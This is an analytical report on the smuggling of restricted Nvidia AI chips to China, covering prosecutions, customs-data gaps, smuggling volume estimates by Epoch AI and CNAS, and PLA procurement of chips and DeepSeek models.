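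In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. They are accused of using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle 74 AI servers, worth about $40 million, into China, according to the news site GZERO Media. At about $540,000 each, the servers cost nearly twice as much as those in Lui's order, which is consistent with their using the newer B300 chip. Although Huang has said that AI servers are too big to smuggle, the weight of these was evidently no great obstacle, since any company that can deliver a server to a data center can also collect one.

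Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case would be one such inspector. Asking buyers stricter questions would not have helped much if the person asking wanted the sale to go through.

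Sellers turn some smugglers away. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the group had failed Nvidia's checks and received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). This is Nvidia's own account and covers only its own sales, but it suggests that the checks can catch a buyer when nobody who works for the seller is helping.

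### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was closer to Nvidia than the buyers in most of these cases. It split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and joined Nvidia's cloud partner program that year. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of that hardware, if any, Megaspeed itself sent to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

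The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Legal 500 reports that the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By late November 2026, neither department had announced charges.

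Megaspeed named Alibaba as a main partner, but renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful. Much of its business would therefore have been hard to judge even with full access, so the investigators had to find out whether the servers themselves had moved to China.

The most specific public evidence on that point is a set of serial numbers that Bloomberg found in Chinese documents in November 2026. The documents placed a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert its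 servers, and said it did not know how this one had reached Shanghai. It declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, so the serial numbers do not show that Megaspeed was involved.

Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. If the records are right, some Nvidia hardware was still reaching the group after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, and a server builder may not know who is on it.

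BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion but did not specify the products or recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's because part of the list's purpose is to let BIS act on a risk before anyone proves a crime. Here, BIS acted 17 months after the inspection. Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that another listed company is a Singapore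 unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

The listing's scope is also disputed. Chris McGuire, the former US official, noted that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal wherever the chip was made.

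Singapore has investigated Megaspeed for false declarations about its purchases. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the company's chips never entered Singapore and only passed through it on the way to other countries, The Korea Times reports. He probably meant that the chips were invoiced through Singapore without entering its customs territory, so an inspector there could find the company's office without finding its servers. Singapore's home ministry said it had asked American authorities repeatedly since September 2025 for help on Super Micro, a supplier in its wider inquiry into server purchases, but had received little, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. Super Micro says it has cooperated and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

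### Dies made for Huawei

A company can also obtain restricted chips by deceiving the factory that makes them. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 US rules have effectively barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.

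Reuters reported that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the Entity List, and that TSMC had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials in reporting that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. If that is right, Huawei got far more processors this way than any of the server cases would have supplied, though each was slower than an H100.

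TSMC apparently delivered the dies to a customer it knew, so nobody needed to hide a shipment. The deception was about whom the dies were for. Foundries, or contract chip manufacturers, know a chip's physical design in great detail, but they had relied largely on the designer to tell them how fast the finished chip would be and who would use it.

BIS changed this with its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. A foundry must now presume that any logic die it makes with an advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometer generation or newer, is a restricted data center chip. The presumption does not apply if a designer that BIS has approved or authorized vouches for the chip, or if the foundry or a BIS-approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. The limit is due to rise in later years for chips without high-bandwidth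 memory, the fast memory that AI processors rely on.

The count is useful because the foundry can estimate it from the size of the die without relying on the customer's word. The count covers the whole package because a designer could otherwise order several small dies and have them joined later. BIS still trusts approved designers, but it has vetted those companies itself. The rule reduces the chance that another front company could order large AI dies from TSMC, but it does not cover servers that a legitimate buyer resells.

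### What the cases have in common

In nearly all of these cases, the declared buyer was not on any blacklist and was in a country where the seller could deliver without a license. The paperwork named that company as the user, and the goods were sent elsewhere after the seller had done its checks. A seller checking every name against the Entity List would not have found OBON, Hao Global, Earthmade or, at the time, Megaspeed or Sophgo.

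There were usually other signs, but different companies held them. The seller knew the size of the order, a bank could see that the money came from China, the electricity company knew whether the buyer had power for a data center, and the freight company had the onward address. Prosecutors could combine these signs afterwards because they can demand bank records and emails. A seller can't demand those records, but it can ask a buyer for a power contract and confirm it with the electricity company.

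The schemes that investigators find are likely to be large, careless or run by people in the United States. All four people charged in a separate conspiracy in Florida in November 2025 lived in the United States, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). A reseller in Malaysia who buys from another reseller there, is paid locally and never travels to the United States is much less likely to appear in an indictment. The cases also can't show how often customer checks fail, because a seller that quietly turns down a suspicious order seldom leaves a public record.

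The cases also reveal little about what anyone did with the chips. To convict someone of unlicensed export, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant willfully sent the chips to China without a license. They do not have to prove what the chips were used for there, so they have little reason to find out. The FBI says that Lui sold to the Chinese government, but that does not show how the chips were used. Tom's Hardware reports that the Super Micro servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. In the Hsu case, the US Attorney said that such chips could help to design weapons and operate drones, but KEDT reports that prosecutors did not speculate about how these were being used.

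## Trade records and estimates of how many chips are diverted

Prosecutors count only the chips they can tie to a defendant. To find out how many others have reached China, researchers look at company records, such as customs declarations and purchasing contracts, then estimate how many chips those records miss. The records identify particular chips and sometimes a buyer, but they cover very few chips. The estimates run to hundreds of thousands of chips and depend heavily on assumptions about smugglers who have not been caught.

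### Shipments and contracts that name the chip

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

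An analyst can spot such a shipment only if the paperwork identifies the goods, so this kind of search misses servers that smugglers declare as ordinary computer parts. In earlier work, C4ADS noticed a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used the same kind of data and found six shipments of H100s and older A100s, worth a total of $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. Some of these shipments may be among the 50.

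C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it searched only about six months of government records and counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the university purchases, adds that buyers often include GPUs in large orders covering many products and vendors. The fact sheet lists the hardware in one Minzu University of China contract only as a "facial recognition server".

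The undercount must be large. At $35,000 a chip, roughly the price in the Lui case, $13.4 million would buy about 380 chips, which with the other 56 makes fewer than 450. Hsu's plea deal alone covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. The C4ADS records are therefore evidence of which routes smugglers use, but they can't be used to estimate how many chips are smuggled.

Some of the university chips may not have been smuggled. One state-owned institute awarded a contract for four A100s, which a reseller could have imported lawfully before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Shanghai Maritime University was seeking two A800s, a version Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023, and had not yet chosen a supplier. These documents show when an institution bought or sought a chip, but not when the chip entered China.

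### Two countries' customs books

A server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' customs statistics, as an export in one and an import in the other. If a smuggler lies to only one customs office, the two figures will differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page on which the research organization lists its findings, gives the result of such a comparison for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports:

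$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. The theory makes sense because an exporter has more to hide than an importer. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, but re-exporting them from Malaysia without a license breaks US law. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, that had been declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If those servers had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, they would have added about $12.2 million to a gap like this.

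But part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Customs offices generally record imports under the country where the goods were made, and exports under the last destination known when the goods leave. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a Hong Kong trader bought an ordinary Malaysian server and only later found a buyer in Shenzhen, China might record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia had recorded an export to Hong Kong. UN trade data count Hong Kong separately from China, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025).

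Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* also notes that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. The missing $3.2 billion therefore need not all be AI servers, though broad codes would not create a gap if both countries used the same code for the same goods. Malaysia's export figures may also leave out goods that only pass through one of its free trade zones.

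Differences in price explain much less. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the declared value, which adds a few percent. Smugglers also charge more than the lawful price. The Financial Times found a premium of around 50 percent in China, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged USD1 billion*. Even if every importer had declared the marked-up price, the declared value of $0.6 billion of goods would have risen to only $0.9 billion.

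The biggest doubt is therefore about servers that went through Hong Kong or Singapore, and Malaysia's recorded exports to those places would help to resolve it. If those exports are also too small to account for the missing servers, smuggling becomes a much more likely explanation. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled H100 servers, it would amount to about 90,000 chips at $35,000 each. Total smuggling could exceed the gap, which leaves out chips that took other routes and chips that smugglers misdeclared in both countries.

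Trade records are also hard to interpret when the goods stay in Southeast Asia. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* cites records showing that Aivres, a Californian server company, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to the region between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The records do not show that anyone illegally sent these computers on to China, and some of the recipients rented computing power to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, so the government apparently cannot identify all of them from its own records.

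### An estimate built on sellers

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. For this paper, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculates a total. Half the simulated totals were below the median.

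Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year.

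It is possible to get close to their median by hand. For ranges this wide, a sensible midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the low figure times the high one. This gives about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

The assumption about sales per vendor matters most. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, vendors sold about 200 chips a year on average, and the model uses that figure as the bottom of its range. Seventy-five vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year at 200 each, and 900,000 at 12,000 each. Grunewald and Fist had reason to go higher than 200, since journalists had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders.

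The model includes another route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. It assumes one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them, so the total diverted could be anywhere from 4,000 to 990,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using this route in addition to the small vendors. If the allegations about Super Micro's buyer in Bangkok are true, that estimate was probably too low, because the buyer ordered on this scale, whether or not it was a cloud company.

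Grunewald and Fist thought the model probably erred in the other direction, understating the difficulties of large-scale smuggling because they had concentrated on how it could succeed. They also allowed a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. In 2023 they had estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was about eleven times as high, largely because journalists had since found much bigger deals.

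They looked for other signs of the trade in online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual GPUs. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for those selling servers and 400 for those selling single cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs

This matches the paper's figure of 100,000, but it is weak support for the estimate. Only some sellers on one site, Baidu Tieba, stated their stock, and some listings are probably fake, according to the paper. Two brokers could also be advertising the same servers. The paper also treats Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 as a sign of diversion. But Nvidia reported revenue by the customer's billing address until November 2025, according to IBTimes UK, so that share doesn't show where the chips were sent.

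### Chips missing abroad and chips for sale in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and draws on more evidence. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit operations, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as more than two.

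Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total smuggled in two ways, from chips that went missing outside China and from sales inside it.

One estimate of the missing chips lists allegations from indictments and news reports. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two entries, Super Micro with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on about 50,000 chips, the difference between the 136,000 or more GPUs that Megaspeed had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly shown that those 50,000 chips are in China. They could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited.

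The simulation allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips went to China. For Super Micro it assumes between half and all of the $2.5 billion in orders, although prosecutors have specified only $510 million. It then reduces the total by about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports and divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become public. At the median detection rate of 25 percent, three more chips were diverted for every one in a known case.

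In a rough calculation, three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing that by a fifth leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's median for this half of the model is 530,000. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions, in H100-equivalents, to show how much each one matters.

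| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China | 10% of diversion detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090,000 | 430,000 | 140,000 |
| Half | 1,530,000 | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| All | 1,970,000 | 790,000 | 250,000 |

Varying the detection rate changes the result eightfold, while varying the Megaspeed assumption nearly doubles it. Yet the detection rate has the least direct evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it does not establish whether the rate is 10 percent or 80 percent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

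Dividing the whole total by one rate is also a problem because it assumes that undetected smuggling is three times the size of the known cases, which are dominated by two very large buyers. If large schemes are easier to notice than small ones, the correction is too big. But some large cases take years to surface. Six months after Epoch AI published its estimate, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who is not on its list, over sales in 2023 and 2024. The $300 million in that case would pay for about 8,600 chips at $35,000 each. The list was therefore incomplete, but including those chips would raise the list's total by only about 3 percent.

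For sales inside China, Epoch AI adapted Grunewald and Fist's multiplication. It kept their range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists were counting vendors. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban increased demand. The Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in about three months, including nearly $400 million by one reseller. Epoch AI assumed that vendors handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and scaled up its estimate to include buyers who arrange their own imports. The median for this half is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

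Epoch AI combined the two halves by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on the missing chips. Averaging narrows the range because a very low total from one half rarely coincides with a very low total from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is therefore higher than the lower limits of the two halves (180,000 and 230,000). Picking one half at random for each run would have kept more of the original uncertainty.

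The narrower range is harder to accept because the two halves of the estimate share some evidence. Several reported deals appear in both, and Epoch AI notes that some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme. The upper limit is more secure in one respect, since both halves allow for totals of 1.6 million or more.

Epoch AI puts its median estimate, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, at roughly a third of China's AI computing power. It also says the known allegations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself, which implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate to that supply gives a smuggled share of 35 percent. The lower and upper limits of the estimate give shares of about 19 and 57 percent. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.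 Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, suggests that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Comparing the two estimates

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 covers an extra year and uses a different unit from Grunewald and Fist's 140,000, so the two can't be compared directly. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI gives medians of 136,000 chips from Grunewald and Fist's model and 169,000 from its own. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 103,000 and 159,000.

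Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is about 24 percent higher than Grunewald and Fist's in number of chips and 54 percent higher in computing power. Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assumed about 67 percent, with more of the slower A100s. Both ranges are very wide, from 13,000 to 599,000 H100-equivalents for Grunewald and Fist and from 64,000 to 419,000 for Epoch AI, so the difference between the medians means little.

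Most of Epoch AI's total comes from 2025, for which its median estimate is 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of computing power tripled from 2024, while the number of chips rose by about two-thirds, because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents for the same year and assumed that more of the chips were H100s.

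These estimates share sources, so their similar results do not independently confirm one another. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and most of its sales range from Grunewald and Fist, and Zakaria started from their 2024 estimate. All three relied on a small set of news investigations. If the typical vendor sold 200 chips a year, all three estimates would be too high.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says he didn’t know Alice Huang was a spy*). By then, Singapore had charged executives of one Nvidia customer with defrauding server suppliers (The Business Times, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*). In October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion".

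Huang gave up the broader denial on December 1, 2026, when he testified under oath in a closed session of the House of Representatives. Accounts of his exact words differ. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had agreed that some chips were diverted to China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. Two days later, Huang told the Senate in public that he believed smuggling was taking place.

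Whether the diversion is "insignificant" depends on what it is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so they are probably a small part of Nvidia's business. But they could be a third of China's supply, which matters more for export controls. Prosecutors also say that $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025, which seems significant in itself.

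Nvidia still denies that Megaspeed diverted chips. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had investigated and found no evidence of diversion, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled to China at Senate hearing*. If the denial is correct, the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 H100-equivalents to 430,000, a large drop that still leaves most of the estimate. Weeks before the hearings, Huang had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. Under oath in the House, he said he did not know how many Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, The Business Times reports. Nvidia could remove much of the doubt by publishing the count with serial numbers and locations.

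### From a total to a use

None of these totals shows who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI's evidence on resale concerns sellers, and its evidence on missing chips mostly ends with a front company or a broker. A customs entry names an importer, which may be a trading firm that never uses the chips itself. An estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be the same whether all of them were running chatbots or a small share were simulating weapons. One percent of that total would be 6,600, which is too few to detect in an estimate whose range is more than a million wide.

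A total also does not show how many of the chips work together. Training a large model requires thousands of closely linked chips, while a laboratory can run many simulations on a few servers. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the reported order for 2,400 H100s came from an electrical appliance company. Thousands of such orders could add up to a very large total without giving any one buyer a large cluster.

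The university contracts are the only records here that regularly state a purpose for the chips. The state-owned institute wanted its four A100s for a communications management platform, and Shanghai Maritime University wanted its chips for operating a container terminal remotely. The buyers wrote these descriptions themselves, before the chips were installed. An investigator can compare the descriptions with the buyer's other work, but the contracts don't show what the chips were later used for.

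## Evidence on military use of chips and models bought for civilian purposes

Most public evidence about how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses AI chips comes from its own purchasing notices. The PLA runs a website where its units invite companies to bid for contracts, and universities post similar notices of their own. Many of these notices state a purpose, as do the university contracts that C4ADS collected, but they are better evidence of what the buyer wanted than of what anyone later did.

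### How many notices there are

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched a larger set of procurement documents for keywords, used a language model to pick out and translate the relevant ones, and then read many of these themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual reality and data storage, so the total is a poor measure of demand for restricted chips. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months, which suggests that it was experimenting.

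WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has the largest count of procurement records that name specific chips. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named a specific AI chip or similar processor. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Each record may cover one chip or hundreds. The A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could still sell that chip in China.

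The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-machine cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, at about $55 million. That is about $116,000 a machine, less than half the price of the eight-chip H100 servers in the Lui case, so these machines probably held fewer or weaker chips.

The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, but don't show the deliveries. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the paper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. His claim is stronger than the records support. Some bids failed, and one military computing institute had to advertise again in a different form.

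Patents are better evidence that chips arrived, because they usually describe completed work. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding 35 patent applications that referred to the use of A100s, all from the National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities known for military research. The same institutions had filed 15 that cited Huawei's AI chips. A university belonging to the PLA's missile force said in a June 2025 filing that it had used A100s to train a system for detecting targets in aerial or satellite images. Reuters could not tell whether these institutions had bought their chips before the 2022 ban. If they had, the patents would be evidence of military use but not of smuggling.

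### What the buyers say the chips are for

Some of the stated purposes are plainly military. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. A military cyber unit wanted four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Others would look ordinary at a civilian hospital. The PLA's Air Force Medical University sought eight H200s in August 2025 for medical AI and disease surveillance, according to Reuters' *Explained* (2025).

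The wording can be hard to interpret, as in the case of Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. It had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Under two of these, its cybersecurity school rented a server with eight H200s for seven months to adapt AI models. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the management school paid for one chip.

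Another of the contracts was for at least 24 A100s to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. The university designs both aircraft and missiles, so the simulations could be of an airliner's wing or a warhead, and the contract does not specify which. The US Entity List restricts supplies to the university whatever their purpose. But anyone trying to measure military use would need to know what the simulations were for, and would also have to decide whether a management school's chips count as military use.

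Reporters also have to judge which buyers have military links. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* counted a university as military-linked if it was one of the Seven Sons, was under Commerce Department restrictions, or had a formal agreement, joint research or technology transfer with the military or defense industry. It excluded universities that had only hosted military visits or recruiters. It found that at least seven military-linked universities had sought access to H200s since June 2025, often to only a small number of chips. Bloomberg could not establish whether any had succeeded and found no evidence that they had broken US rules.

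Public notices leave out classified purchases, which presumably include the most sensitive work, and the notices can disappear. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* describes a September notice seeking two more H200s for Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school. Neither that notice nor the October one was still accessible the day after the Reuters report. Probasco and colleagues studied requests that are no longer online and withheld citations to individual documents, so outsiders can't easily check their reading. A fall in the number of notices could therefore mean the military is buying fewer American chips, or only that it has stopped advertising for them.

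### Military use of commercial models

The military can also benefit from chips it never has, by using AI models that companies trained on them. DeepSeek is the best known of the Chinese companies that publish their models, and its releases in the winter of 2024–25 performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time.

Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports dozens of such documents over six months. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny fraction of the PLA's purchasing. According to McFaul and Bresnick, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Others wanted DeepSeek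 for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, for propaganda, and for a practice network for rehearsing cyberattacks.

There is very little evidence about how well any of this works. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, but Reuters could not verify this. Chinese military researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation were more doubtful. They found that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that some tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. The notices show that the military is trying these models widely, but they don't show that the models make it more effective in combat.

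### From an H800 to a military server

DeepSeek's history shows that chips bought for a truthfully stated civilian purpose can still contribute to military use. Reuters' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* explains that a Chinese AI company could lawfully buy H800 chips until the United States restricted them in 2023. The company could have truthfully said that the chips were for developing language models.

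Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 58 days on a hypothetical 2,000 chips. Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, according to a January letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). The committee had obtained Nvidia records covering 2024. Moolenaar accuses Nvidia of helping a company whose models the PLA now uses, but he accepts that at the time DeepSeek was on no US blacklist and nothing public identified it as a military contractor.

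In January 2025, a month after publishing V3's weights, DeepSeek published R1, which it had made by training V3 further. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, an account of a Business Insider investigation, describes three later PLA requests for at least eight H20s each to run R1. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold R1's 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

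Nvidia was therefore last able to observe the work directly in 2024, when its engineers were helping with the training. Even if they had watched every calculation, they would have seen a company building a general-purpose language model, as it said it was. Other people decided to use the model for military work after the computation had finished. Once the weights were public, Nvidia could learn about that decision only from the sort of notices that journalists read. Some of the contractors that build DeepSeek systems for the PLA use Huawei hardware, so tracing a military system might not even lead back to an Nvidia chip.

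US officials say that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence services. If it was already doing so in 2024, the US government may have had information it could have given Nvidia, even though there was none in the public record. But the notices do not prove that DeepSeek cooperated with the military, since a military unit can download its R1 model without asking.

Moolenaar argues that the case shows chip sales to supposedly civilian Chinese companies will inevitably violate the ban on military use, even if the seller certifies that the end use is non-military. He asked the Commerce Department to clarify its rules to prevent the kind of access the PLA gained through DeepSeek. His request suggests that the rules do not clearly cover a model that is put to military use only after its developer has released it.

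A buyer's business can change, as can its use of a model. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 1,560 organizations won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, and that all but 338 of them, nearly four-fifths, won only one. A seller that checked one of these organizations a month before it won its only contract might have found no military work.

### Whether limits on chips can still work

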